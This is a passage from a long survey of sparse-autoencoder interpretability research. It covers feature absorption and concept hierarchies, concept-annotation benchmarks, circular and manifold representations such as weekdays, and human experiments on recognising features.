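In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed a Matryoshka design, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and should make absorption harder. In one version with 6,144 features, the first 96 have to rebuild the activations on their own, then the first 288, and so on in six steps. The smallest dictionary has no room for a "short" feature, so its S feature must be active on "short", or the reconstruction at that step will lack p. Later features can then add what is specific to the word. Another nested design, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, keeps the dictionary the same size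 and varies the number of active features, so the dictionary has to rebuild the activations from only the 64 strongest features as well as from many more.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested both designs and four others. They used activations from three vision models, including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

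They first set out what a good hierarchy requires. If "tennis" is the parent of "tennis racket" and "tennis serve", the children should be more specific than the parent and similar to each other. The parent should be active whenever a child is, usually at least as strongly, and should become stronger when its children do. When "tennis" is active, at least one of its children should often be active too.

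Most of the designs don't specify which features are parents of others, so Grandien and colleagues counted one feature as the parent of another if the first was active in at least 90% of the cases where the second was, giving more weight to strong activations. By this rule, even an ordinary TopK autoencoder for CLIP had about a third of its features in a hierarchy, and the children were mostly more specific than their parents. But its hierarchy, like those of almost all the designs, was mostly two levels deep.

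The exception was Zaigrajew and colleagues' design, which produced five or six levels and included more than half of its features. In one branch, a feature for birds has a child for chickens, which has children for roosters, hens and eggs. Angels are also under birds, presumably because of their wings. Another branch groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables under "pool". This branch is easy to name because captions use the same word for all of these, but it is not very human-like, since few people would think of a billiards table and a swimming pool as the same kind of thing.

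Some of this depth may also come from near-duplicate features. About 1,700 of the roughly 3,300 features in the hierarchy have a sibling so similar that more than half of the pictures that activate either one activate both.

Bussmann and colleagues' design reduced absorption, but its features were mostly broad, and parents were hardly more abstract than their children. Hedging might contribute, since the first 96 features form a very small dictionary, but Grandien and colleagues did not test that. A third design fixes the hierarchy in advance, with 361 parents that have 16 children each. Its children reliably followed their parents, but many had no recognisable meaning. For example, one parent was active on environmental scenes and pollution, but the pictures that activated its children had no clear connection to either.

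Absorption also has a milder form, in which the parent stays active but becomes weaker as its children become stronger. Families with this pattern were common in every design, although the average correlation between parents and children was positive. The earlier derivation shows how this can happen. If the direction for "short" tilts only 30 degrees from c towards p, rebuilding x takes a strength of 1.15 for "short" and 0.42 for S. The total is 1.58, compared with 2 for separate features and 1.41 for full absorption. Tilting further towards p lowers the penalty and weakens the S feature.

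Because of the 90% rule, pairs with severe absorption never entered most of these hierarchies, so the results understate how common absorption is. Grandien and colleagues also measured how specific a feature is by using a vision model, instead of people, to judge how similar its pictures are to one another. On the ImageNet hierarchy, a standard set of nested image categories, this measure put the more specific category below the more general one in 94% of pairs. The researchers suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent parents and children might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

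### Changing one attribute of a bird

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compare features directly with human annotations of images. One dataset, CUB, lists 312 attributes of birds, such as a cone-shaped bill or brown upperparts. The other, COCO, lists which of 80 kinds of object appear in everyday scenes. They trained four designs of autoencoder, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features, on activations from CLIP and from DINOv2, a model trained on images alone.

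To match a feature with an attribute, they ignore the feature's strength and record only whether it is active on each image. They then compute the F1 score from precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose 100 birds have a striped breast. Feature A is active on 50 of them and on no other bird, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Feature B is active on 40 of the other striped birds and on 10 birds without stripes, so its F1 is 0.53. If we label a bird striped when either feature is active, we correctly label 90 of the 100 striped birds and mislabel 10 unstriped ones, so the F1 is 0.9.

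Klotz and colleagues build such groups one feature at a time. They choose the feature that fits best, set aside the instances it covers, and then choose the feature that best fits the rest. They stop when the score no longer improves or the group has three features. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain features that match by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

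Groups of features consistently scored higher than single features, as we would expect if splitting spreads concepts over several features. But even the groups did much worse than a simple classifier trained on the annotations, so the activations contain information about these attributes that the dictionaries do not isolate.

A feature or group can get a high F1 score for a category by responding to something that often occurs with it. The four pictures that most activated one autoencoder's best match for the COCO category "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. Similarly, a group matched to orange upperparts was active on birds with orange underparts. It seems to respond to orange plumage anywhere on the bird.

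To separate such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing at a time. They made 2,933 usable pairs of bird pictures in which, for example, a solid breast becomes spotted while the bird's pose and background stay the same. In another 2,534 pairs, an object disappears from an everyday scene. A feature that responds to the ball itself should switch off when the ball disappears, even though the tennis court remains.

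Their TAPAScore (for "targeted attribute perturbation alignment") measures this. A group counts as on, with a value of 1, if any of its features is active, and otherwise as off, with a value of 0. For each pair, they subtract the value before the edit from the value after it. The score is the average change for the added attribute minus the average change for the removed one:

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

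In a hypothetical set of 100 edits from solid to spotted, the "spotted" group switches on in 40 and off in 5, so Δadd is 0.35. The "solid" group switches off in 30 and on in 5, so Δrem is −0.25. The TAPAScore is 0.60. Features that switched at random would score about zero, because changes in the two directions would cancel out. For the everyday scenes, only Δrem counts.

The score was near zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, and clearly higher for trained autoencoders. Several established measures failed the same check, and one gave the untrained autoencoder a better score than the trained ones. The result is encouraging because random baselines had done well on automated interpretability scores. But this comparison was easier, because Klotz and colleagues did not include autoencoders with only some parts frozen, which were the hardest baselines to beat in Korznikov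 and colleagues' tests.

Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations for birds, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. For everyday scenes, both scores rose until the dictionary had roughly 512 to 1,024 features, and then the TAPAScore fell for three of the four designs. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes are the best compromise.

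There are exceptions, such as the Matryoshka design, which got its best TAPAScore on everyday scenes with 2,048 features. With DINOv2, the decline was milder overall, and the Matryoshka design did best on birds at the largest sizes. What counts as a moderate size also depends on the amount of data. For two designs, larger dictionaries rebuilt new bird pictures less accurately, which suggests that they had begun to fit peculiarities of a small training set. The result is therefore weak evidence about the best size for a language model's dictionary, which may have millions of features and far more training text.

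The edits and annotations are imperfect too. When Klotz and colleagues rechecked a sample of bird pairs that their automatic filter had passed, they rejected about 11%. Some apparent mismatches are annotation errors. One bird, for example, visibly has stripes but lacks the label. Features matched to unedited attributes still changed in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for everyday scenes. The researchers consider these rates low, but they make a change in one feature weak evidence of what changed in a picture.

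Editing the image is a better test of whether a feature matches a concept than counting how often the two occur together, because it changes the concept while keeping most of what usually appears with it. It does not test whether the model uses the feature, because it changes the input and not the feature itself.

### Three notions of a match

An F1 score measures how closely a feature matches a concept. Zhang and colleagues define what a perfect match would be. They treat a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, which can be compared directly with the set of inputs on which a feature is active.

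A feature *detects* a concept if it is active on every instance of that concept. This definition requires perfect recall but allows any number of false positives, so Ronge and colleagues' "climate change" feature, which is active on nearly every token, would come close to detecting any concept.

A feature *separates* a concept if it is also inactive on everything else in the data. Separation therefore depends on what else the data includes. In a collection of swans and crows, a feature for white things separates the swans, but it would not if the collection also included white geese.

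*Approximation* is stricter because it covers all activation vectors, including those far from anything in the data. Its error is the probability that the feature and the concept disagree on a vector drawn from some chosen distribution. If the distribution included white geese, the feature for white things would have a large error as an approximation of "swan". Most tests of features measure detection or separation, but applying a concept to new cases requires something closer to approximation.

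Geometry limits which concepts a feature can separate. In the standard design, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. If a network represents temperature along a line, one boundary can separate "hot" from the rest. "Warm" lies between hot and cold, so separating it takes two features that are both active, one for "warmer than cold" and one for "cooler than hot". Requiring several features to be active together can't separate "extreme temperatures", because any feature that is active for both hot and cold is also active for everything in between. Similarly, if other dogs lie between two spaniels, no such combination can separate spaniels from other dogs.

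(Zhang and colleagues require every feature in a group to be active, whereas Klotz and colleagues require only one. Their groups narrow down a broad feature, while those of Klotz and colleagues piece together narrow ones.)

Zhang and colleagues made artificial data in which other concepts surrounded one concept on all sides. The best single feature of one standard autoencoder had an F1 of 0.41 for that concept, and seven features together reached 0.89. In a set of photographs, combining five features raised the score for the tench, a fish, from 0.45 to 0.77. But whether a concept needs several features also depends on the autoencoder's design. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature's competitors help to shape its boundary, and a single TopK feature gave the best score of all for 12 of 15 real categories of images and review sentences.

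The result also depends on whether a researcher starts from a concept and looks for the features that fit it best, or starts from features and looks for the best description. Using artificial data with overlapping concepts, Zhang and colleagues found the best group of features for each concept, then checked which concept best described that group. When a concept's features also covered the whole of another concept, the best description was a different concept in about 80% of cases. For the concepts that were covered, it was different in less than 5%. So a researcher who searches for a broad concept may find a feature that someone else, starting from the feature's examples, would reasonably give another name.

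### First letters in 36 dictionaries

Zhang and colleagues then returned to first letters, using 36 autoencoders for the open model Gemma-2-2B and about 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. The set of tokens that activated the feature roughly matched the set beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases.

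Most of the sets were too wide. The feature for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and such features often responded to tokens with the letter in second place. Zhang and colleagues say the autoencoders learned roughly "the letter near the start". Ordinary checks can miss the difference. A rule describing the B feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

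The 70% requirement may account for some of the mismatch. If absorption leaves a precise B feature active on only 60% of B-words, the requirement excludes it in favour of a wider one. Still, someone who needs a feature that covers most B-words would face the same choice between precision and coverage.

Across the dictionaries, almost none of the absorbing features covered a subset of the general feature's tokens, unlike what the derivation with "short" would suggest, and about half of the tokens that activated them began with other letters. In one TopK dictionary, for example, the S feature missed 682 tokens that begin with S, and 306 of these activated a feature for the fragment "st", which is also active on "estanding". Many of the absorbing features represented a word along with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem".

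In the derivation, absorption adds no reconstruction error only if the specific category lies entirely within the general one, so absorption cannot be the whole explanation here. When the general feature was inactive in the TopK dictionaries, it was usually because K other features were stronger. Features that overlap with it displaced it, which can happen without a hierarchy.

Relaxing sparsity, so that the autoencoders could have more features active at once, reduced absorption. When the specific feature was active, the probability that the general one was also active rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and eventually to 0.99. By the last stage, however, the features had become polysemantic and therefore harder to interpret.

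Spelling also provides a known hierarchy, since every token that begins with "st" begins with "s". Zhang and colleagues checked 58,104 pairs of nested categories. The narrower category's feature was active on a proper subset of the tokens that activated the broader category's feature in only 0.8% of pairs. In 39%, both categories had the same feature, as with "w" and "wa". In another 29%, neither feature's set of tokens contained the other's. The prefix "tw", for instance, ended up under W instead of T, because the features for both letters cover it and the one for W is narrower.

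The dictionaries do contain some hierarchies that people would recognise. Zhang and colleagues set aside the human categories and looked only for features that were active mostly when another feature was active. They found features for Reuters and CNN under one for news media. When the upper feature was active on less than 1% of tokens, about 70% of the pairs matched a specific kind with a more general one, as in this example. But 87% of the lower features were under an upper feature active on at least 1% of tokens.

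## Days of the week and other concepts that are not one direction

Concepts can be related in ways other than nesting. The days of the week form a cycle, and anyone who has the concept of Tuesday can say that it follows Monday and comes three days after Saturday. A dictionary could have a feature for every day, each with perfect precision and recall, and still not represent the cycle.

### Seven points on a circle

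Suppose that a network represents the days in a plane. Number them from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and put day d at the point

(cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7)

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and the other days follow around a circle in steps of about 51 degrees. The two coordinates together identify the day, but neither means much alone. For example, the horizontal coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday.

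A sparse autoencoder could rebuild these points from four features that point right, left, up and down. Tuesday would need "right" at strength 0.62 and "up" at strength 0.78, for a total of 1.40, and the average total over the week would be about 1.27. With seven features, one for each day's direction, each day would need only one feature, at strength 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven features, just as it favoured a feature for red circles over separate ones for colour and shape.

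Each of the seven features is easy to name, but the labels and the texts that activate the features don't show that the network places Tuesday next to Wednesday. Readers infer that from their own knowledge of the calendar. The labels and texts could be exactly the same if the network had put the days around the circle in alphabetical order. The angles between the features do show the network's order. Their cosine is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

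### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in real models. They grouped sparse features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape of the result. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, one group of features produced the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

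Any two directions span a plane, so a two-dimensional plot doesn't prove that the network represents something two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into simpler parts. The parts could be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with separate directions for breeds of dog. A circle doesn't split into independent parts because its coordinates constrain each other, so if one coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 1, the other must be 0.

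Real activations fit this definition only to a degree, so Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how well they fit. The group for days of the week ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The researchers could interpret few of the other groups, and they don't know whether interpretable groups are rare or their method misses them.

Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" test whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have a human-like arrangement of the days without being able to reason with it.

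The researchers then edited the activation at the word for the day in Mistral and Llama. They swapped its point on the circle for another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average, so that only the circle carried information about the day. In the early layers, this shifted the model towards the new answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried other points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. This is good evidence that the models use the circle to determine the day.

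### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not turn a point six steps around a circle of months, though that would be a natural method.

They showed this by moving results between prompts. At layer 18 of 32, they took the part of the activation that represents the sum in "6+8=" and put it into a question about months, and the model answered "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. They also moved the result for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, and the model tended to answer 14 (or sometimes 114) instead of 2. The activation at this layer also differed between 3 and 15, although both lead to March. When the model had given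 the wrong month, the moved result still produced the right sum in 63% of cases.

The circle of months is present at the word "August". At the end of the prompt, where the model computes the answer, a circle appears only at layers 22 to 25, after the addition. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, because Engels and colleagues changed which day or month went into the calculation, and that edit would have the same effect whether the model turned a point around a circle or added numbers.

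The model does the addition using separate circles, whose periods include 2, 5 and 10. These periods suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, help compute sums for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. (A later section describes how a model adds ordinary numbers.)

So a model can arrange the months as people do but calculate with them differently. To find the month six months after August, some people would count forward, while others would add 8 and 6 and then subtract 12, which is roughly what the model does. But the model finds the sum, 14, from its position in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, which few people would do. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, and they did not trace how the model gets from 14 to February.

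### Between Tuesday and Wednesday

The points between days on the circle may also mean something. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a day's point in Mistral slightly towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. This suggested that the circle might represent continuous time.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The researchers also moved the point for Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which changed the predicted time by little more than a minute. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed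 it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day mostly outside that plane.

Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations between the days on the circle either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre, staying close to the line between the centre and one of the two days. When the researchers moved the activation around the circle at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

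Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They caution that nobody fully understands why models are less sensitive to changes near some activations, which makes that part of the evidence weaker. They also note that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently.

If they are right, it makes sense for a dictionary to have one feature for each day of the week, and a description of those features only needs to add how they are arranged. It is less clear where a dictionary should divide a concept without natural boundaries, such as temperature.

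### How dictionaries divide a manifold

Researchers call such curved shapes manifolds. A bent wire is a simple example, because it curves through three dimensions but an ant on it can only go forwards or backwards. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report that activations for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B lie on manifolds. The colour activations form a bowl-like surface, with hue varying around it.

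A dictionary can represent a manifold with a few features that are all active everywhere on it and vary in strength from point to point, as two coordinates describe a circle. It can also cover the manifold with many features, each active on one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five designs and found an inefficient mixture of the two. The features responded to particular stretches but overlapped, and reconstructing a manifold required many more features than the manifold has dimensions.

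Some of the individual features still match human concepts. On the manifold for years, certain features are active for one year in every ten and represent the last digit, while others carry information about the decade. A reader could identify 1987 by combining "ends in 7" with "the 1980s".

Other pieces are much harder to understand. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve on which words lie according to how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". It lists automatic labels for 23 features that rebuild the curve. Seventeen of the labels concern words or fragments containing "or", such as "Horde", "Corporate" and "morph". The rest include human evolution, right triangles and the boundaries between HTML tags. No label mentions rhyme. Someone who read all 23 together might notice the shared spelling, but would probably miss it reading them one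 at a time. Goodfire doesn't explain how it found the curve, so it's hard to judge how typical the example is.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model also represents the number of characters in a line along a curve. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* followed the same set-up in open models and found features whose strength rises to a peak and then falls along the line. The features' automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

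Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble concepts that were split across several features by grouping those features. Grouping by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the features for colours, days and temperatures. Real features can contain more than a position on a manifold, so the angles between them are less informative than in the worked example.

Grouping features by which ones are active together worked better. For each pair of features, Bhalla and colleagues estimated how much one being active raises or lowers the chance that the other is active, after accounting for how common each is and for the influence of the other features. Features that jointly span a manifold tend to be active together, while features for separate stretches of it tend to exclude each other, so a strong positive or negative link can reveal a group. The method found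 groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for imprecision in scientific measurements. But the comparison of grouping methods used only three features from each of three manifolds, and Bhalla and colleagues consider any such grouping after training unreliable.

Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that manifolds explain why dictionaries from different training runs disagree. If one dictionary divides the circle of hues into six parts, another could shift all the boundaries by 20 degrees and rebuild the colours just as well. Both would be correct, although their features would have different labels. The explanation is plausible for continuous concepts, but they did not measure how much of the disagreement it accounts for.

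### Blocks of features

Another approach is to change the autoencoder so that it doesn't divide manifolds. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups the directions into blocks and limits the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions. Inside an active block, the directions can have any combination of strengths, including negative ones.

A single block with two directions would be enough to represent the days of the week. If the strengths of the two directions are z₁ and z₂, their combined size √(z₁² + z₂²) shows whether the text mentions a day, and the angle of the point (z₁, z₂) shows which one. The autoencoder uses the same block for every day, so learning a separate component for each day has no benefit.

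Fel and colleagues first tested blocks on artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The blocks recovered on average 93 to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The data were designed to fit the assumptions behind blocks, so this shows that blocks work well if networks represent concepts as manifolds, but it doesn't show whether they do.

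The results on real networks are more informative, though they all concern images. In the vision model DINOv3, the average block used about three dimensions, even when it could use up to 16. In InceptionV1, earlier researchers had found neurons that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles. Sparse features filled most of the gaps between these ranges, but each feature also covered only a narrow range. One block covered curves at every angle and reconstructed them as a single loop.

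The strength of another block, in DINOv3, tracked the true brightness of computer-generated objects as Fel and colleagues moved an artificial sun around them. This held across objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot. People also think of brightness as a matter of degree, so a block with a continuous range seems to match the concept more naturally than separate features for dim, bright and very bright.

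However, blocks are harder to describe than single features. A label such as "curves" gives only the topic, and researchers must still work out what changes from place to place inside the block. The block's axes don't help, because any rotation of them describes the block equally well. Fel and colleagues also suspect that applying blocks directly to language would be a mistake, because concepts in language may be organised differently.

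### Regions, typical cases and symbols

Theories of human concepts also differ over whether concepts are separate units or parts of a continuous space. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors describes a concept as a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, saturation and brightness. He proposes that natural concepts are convex regions, so if two shades are green, every shade between them is green too.

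In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Gärdenfors's account can explain this if typical cases lie near the middle of a region and unusual ones near its edge.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued instead, in *The Language of Thought* (1975), that thinking uses discrete symbols, much as a sentence uses words. The symbols for a robin and a penguin need not resemble each other any more than the two words do. An advantage of this view is that symbols combine easily, whereas typicality often doesn't. For example, a guppy is a typical pet fish, but not a typical pet or a typical fish.

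A sparse feature resembles a symbol in that it can be present or absent and has its own label. It also has a strength, which could represent how typical an example is. In the standard design, the feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so its region is convex. But its strength increases the further an activation lies in the feature's direction, so the strongest example is the most extreme one, whereas Gärdenfors places the most typical example in the middle of the region.

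On a circle, this difference disappears. Let x be an activation and p a feature's direction, both of length one, and let x·p be the sum of the products of their coordinates. Then

(distance between x and p)² = 2 − 2(x·p)

The larger x·p is, the closer x is to p. A Tuesday feature that reads along its own direction would therefore be strongest at Tuesday and weaker for the days on either side, like a region around a typical case. A group of such features looks much like a conceptual space divided into regions, although a single feature looks more like a symbol that varies in strength.

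A feature's varying strength isn't enough to decide between these views. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although every whole number is either odd or even. Similarly, a bird feature could be stronger for robins than for penguins even if the model treats both as fully birds.

Shades between blue and green would make a better test. If the model works with separate symbols, its answers should stay the same across slightly different shades of blue and change abruptly at the boundary with green. If it works with a space of qualities, descriptions of turquoise should produce activations between those for blue and green. Moving an activation into that range should also make the model's answers fit turquoise, for example when it is asked which paints to mix.

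Bhalla and colleagues found that the model's colour names changed smoothly as they moved activations between shades, which favours a continuous space. But smooth changes can be misleading, because Gupta and colleagues got much smoother changes for weekdays when they intervened close to the output than early in the network. A good test of colour should therefore include early layers.

### Reading the pieces together

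Features that each cover a small part of a continuous concept can still be useful. A road atlas also divides a continuous landscape into pages, and readers can follow a road across them because each page gives the numbers of its neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues accept that an autoencoder that rebuilds activations well must preserve their geometry, but they object that the geometry is hard to see in individual features. Goodfire criticises sparse autoencoders but still considers them valuable because they can break a model down into features at scale without labelled examples.

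An adequate description of a Tuesday feature would include the other six days, the angles between them and the results of moving an activation from one day to the next. Reporting such relations for a whole dictionary is much harder. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, which form almost 600 trillion pairs, so finding the important relations depends on automatic grouping.

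## Experiments in which people try to recognise features

Most of the evidence so far comes from language models that judge labels, or from categories that people annotated in advance. Neither shows whether a person can work out what a feature responds to by looking at examples. Some researchers have tested this with methods from psychophysics, which measures how people respond to controlled stimuli such as pictures. They show people examples that activate a feature and ask them to recognise the feature in new ones. Someone who succeeds can apply the feature's category to new cases, which is part of having a concept.

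### Choosing between two pictures

The earlier experiments of this kind tested single neurons. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed crowd workers nine pictures that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it least. The workers then saw two new pictures, one of each kind, and chose the one they thought activated the neuron more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons in nine vision models, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

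People chose correctly about 80% of the time, and neither larger models nor more training data improved this. People did no better with any of the newer models than with GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the 2014 network with the cat-and-car neuron. Models whose decisions were more like people's weren't easier to understand either.

The 80% accuracy comes from the easiest version of the test, in which the new pictures were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme pictures, from the 99th percentile of activations, and accuracy fell sharply. When the explanations were synthetic pictures generated to activate the neuron, accuracy fell almost to chance. People had learned how the neuron responds to the most extreme pictures, which told them little about how it responds to others.

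Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether neurons that are active on fewer pictures are easier to recognise, as one might expect if sparsity makes components understandable. They found no meaningful relationship. This is only weak evidence against sparse autoencoders, which look for new directions rather than selecting the sparsest neurons.

### Clicking where a feature is active

In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested whether people could recognise features from sparse autoencoders. They trained an autoencoder on the last layer of each of six vision models and recruited 228 people, about 40 per model. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture of what activates it, photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of the parts of those photographs that matter most. They then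 clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph.

To score a click, the researchers find the percentile of the clicked pixel in the new photograph's heatmap. They rescale the result so that a pixel with the heatmap's average value scores 50%, which they treat as chance. Suppose that the average value is at the 60th percentile and someone clicks on a pixel at the 90th. If the scale is even between the average and the top, the score is

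50 + 50 × (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 87.5%

A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that four clicks in five hit the right place.

The table gives the scores, along with two measures of how often each model agrees with people about which pictures are similar.

| Model | Trained on | Recognition (%) | Coarse agreement (%) | Fine agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled pictures | 86.0 | 50.6 | 83.9 |
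| ViT-S | labelled pictures | 80.3 | 47.5 | 85.2 |
| DINOv3 | pictures alone | 80.0 | 43.3 | 87.8 |
| CLIP | pictures and captions | 79.7 | 50.7 | 83.5 |
| SigLIP | pictures and captions | 71.4 | 40.8 | 85.1 |
| DINOv2 | pictures alone | 71.0 | 41.9 | 86.8 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that the four models trained without category labels are consistently less interpretable than the two trained with them, ViT-S and ViT-B. But DINOv3 and CLIP are within a point of ViT-S, so the conclusion depends mostly on ViT-B. ViT-B is arguably the right comparison, because it is similar in size to the four models, while ViT-S is smaller. However, it is the only model of that size trained with labels, so its features could be easier to recognise for some other reason.

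The choice of features also limits what we can conclude from the scores. Colin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each model, took one photograph from each of ImageNet's broader categories, and tested the three features that mattered most when the classifier labelled it. These are good features to test for explaining a classification, but the scores may not hold for the thousands of others in the dictionary. The most important features for recognising a turtle are also likely to be active somewhere on the turtle, and many people would click there without any explanation. A control group that saw only the new photographs would have shown how much this matters, but the researchers report none.

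They don't report a comparison with neurons or random directions either. Their results suggest that people can locate many of the important features, but not that the autoencoder made this easier. The 80% that Zimmermann and colleagues found for neurons can't serve as the comparison, because it comes from a different task.

### Which picture is the odd one out?

The agreement scores in the table come from an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two. Given a violin, a trumpet and a lemon, most people would choose the lemon. A model can usually take the same test if researchers treat the two pictures with the most similar activations as a pair and the third as the odd one out. The agreement score is the share of triplets on which the model and the people choose the same picture. Colin and colleagues give 33% as the score expected by chance.

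The kind of similarity the task measures depends on the pictures. The coarse triplets show different everyday objects, so people mostly judge by what the objects are. The pictures in the fine triplets have similar content but differ in details such as pose or layout.

Across the six models, recognition scores correlated positively with coarse agreement (r = 0.84, p = 0.04) but not significantly with fine agreement (r = −0.41, p = 0.42). DINOv2, for example, has the second-highest fine agreement and the lowest recognition score. Colin and colleagues suggest that features become easier to recognise when a model organises things by meaning as people do. Such a link would not be obvious, since people can recognise an isolated feature without knowing its neighbours.

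Six models are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.84 runs from 0.09 to 0.98 by a standard approximation, so the true relationship could be very weak. The researchers also tested a third possible predictor, classification accuracy (r = −0.48, p = 0.33), and the p-value of 0.04 for the 0.84 correlation would not be significant after the usual correction for three tests. CLIP has the highest coarse agreement but comes fourth in recognition.

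The lack of correlation with fine agreement is just as uncertain. The six models differ by only about four points on that measure, so a correlation with recognition scores would be hard to detect. The study is an extended abstract for a 2026 conference, and its main finding is best read as a hypothesis to test on many more models.

### Finding the intruder

People taking the click test don't have to say what the feature represents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, define a feature as interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, even if no one can describe the difference.

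Their main test is another kind of odd-one-out task. The judge sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature at similar strengths. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder, so the presence of highlighting doesn't reveal the intruder. A judge who guessed at random would be right 20% of the time.

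The human judges were the researchers themselves. They tested 105 features from four autoencoders for SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, mostly with 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

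People who study sparse autoencoders may be unusually good at this test, so it would be useful to repeat it with outsiders. The two researchers largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.87 between their scores on 40 features that both judged, although each feature had only three to five sets of passages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar results, and its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. People mostly did better than the model, so it wasn't succeeding by finding patterns too complicated for them to see. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated less strongly with the human scores (0.52).

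Paulo and Belrose's other method needs no large language model. It uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that similar texts have similar vectors. For a new passage that activates the feature, they calculate

Δ = (average cosine with activating passages) − (average cosine with non-activating passages)

A positive Δ means that the passage is closer to the ones it belongs with. They do the reverse for a passage that doesn't activate the feature and combine the results into a score. (A 2024 paper by Zimmermann and other colleagues, on measuring interpretability without human participants, was one of the inspirations for this method.)

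The embedding scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human intruder scores, about the same as a language model's scores in that comparison (0.75). Paulo and Belrose first trained the embedding model on about 300 features from another dictionary, and without that training the correlation was 0.42. They chose those features for their high scores on two tests that use verbal labels, so the method isn't entirely independent of labels.

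### What a test without labels misses

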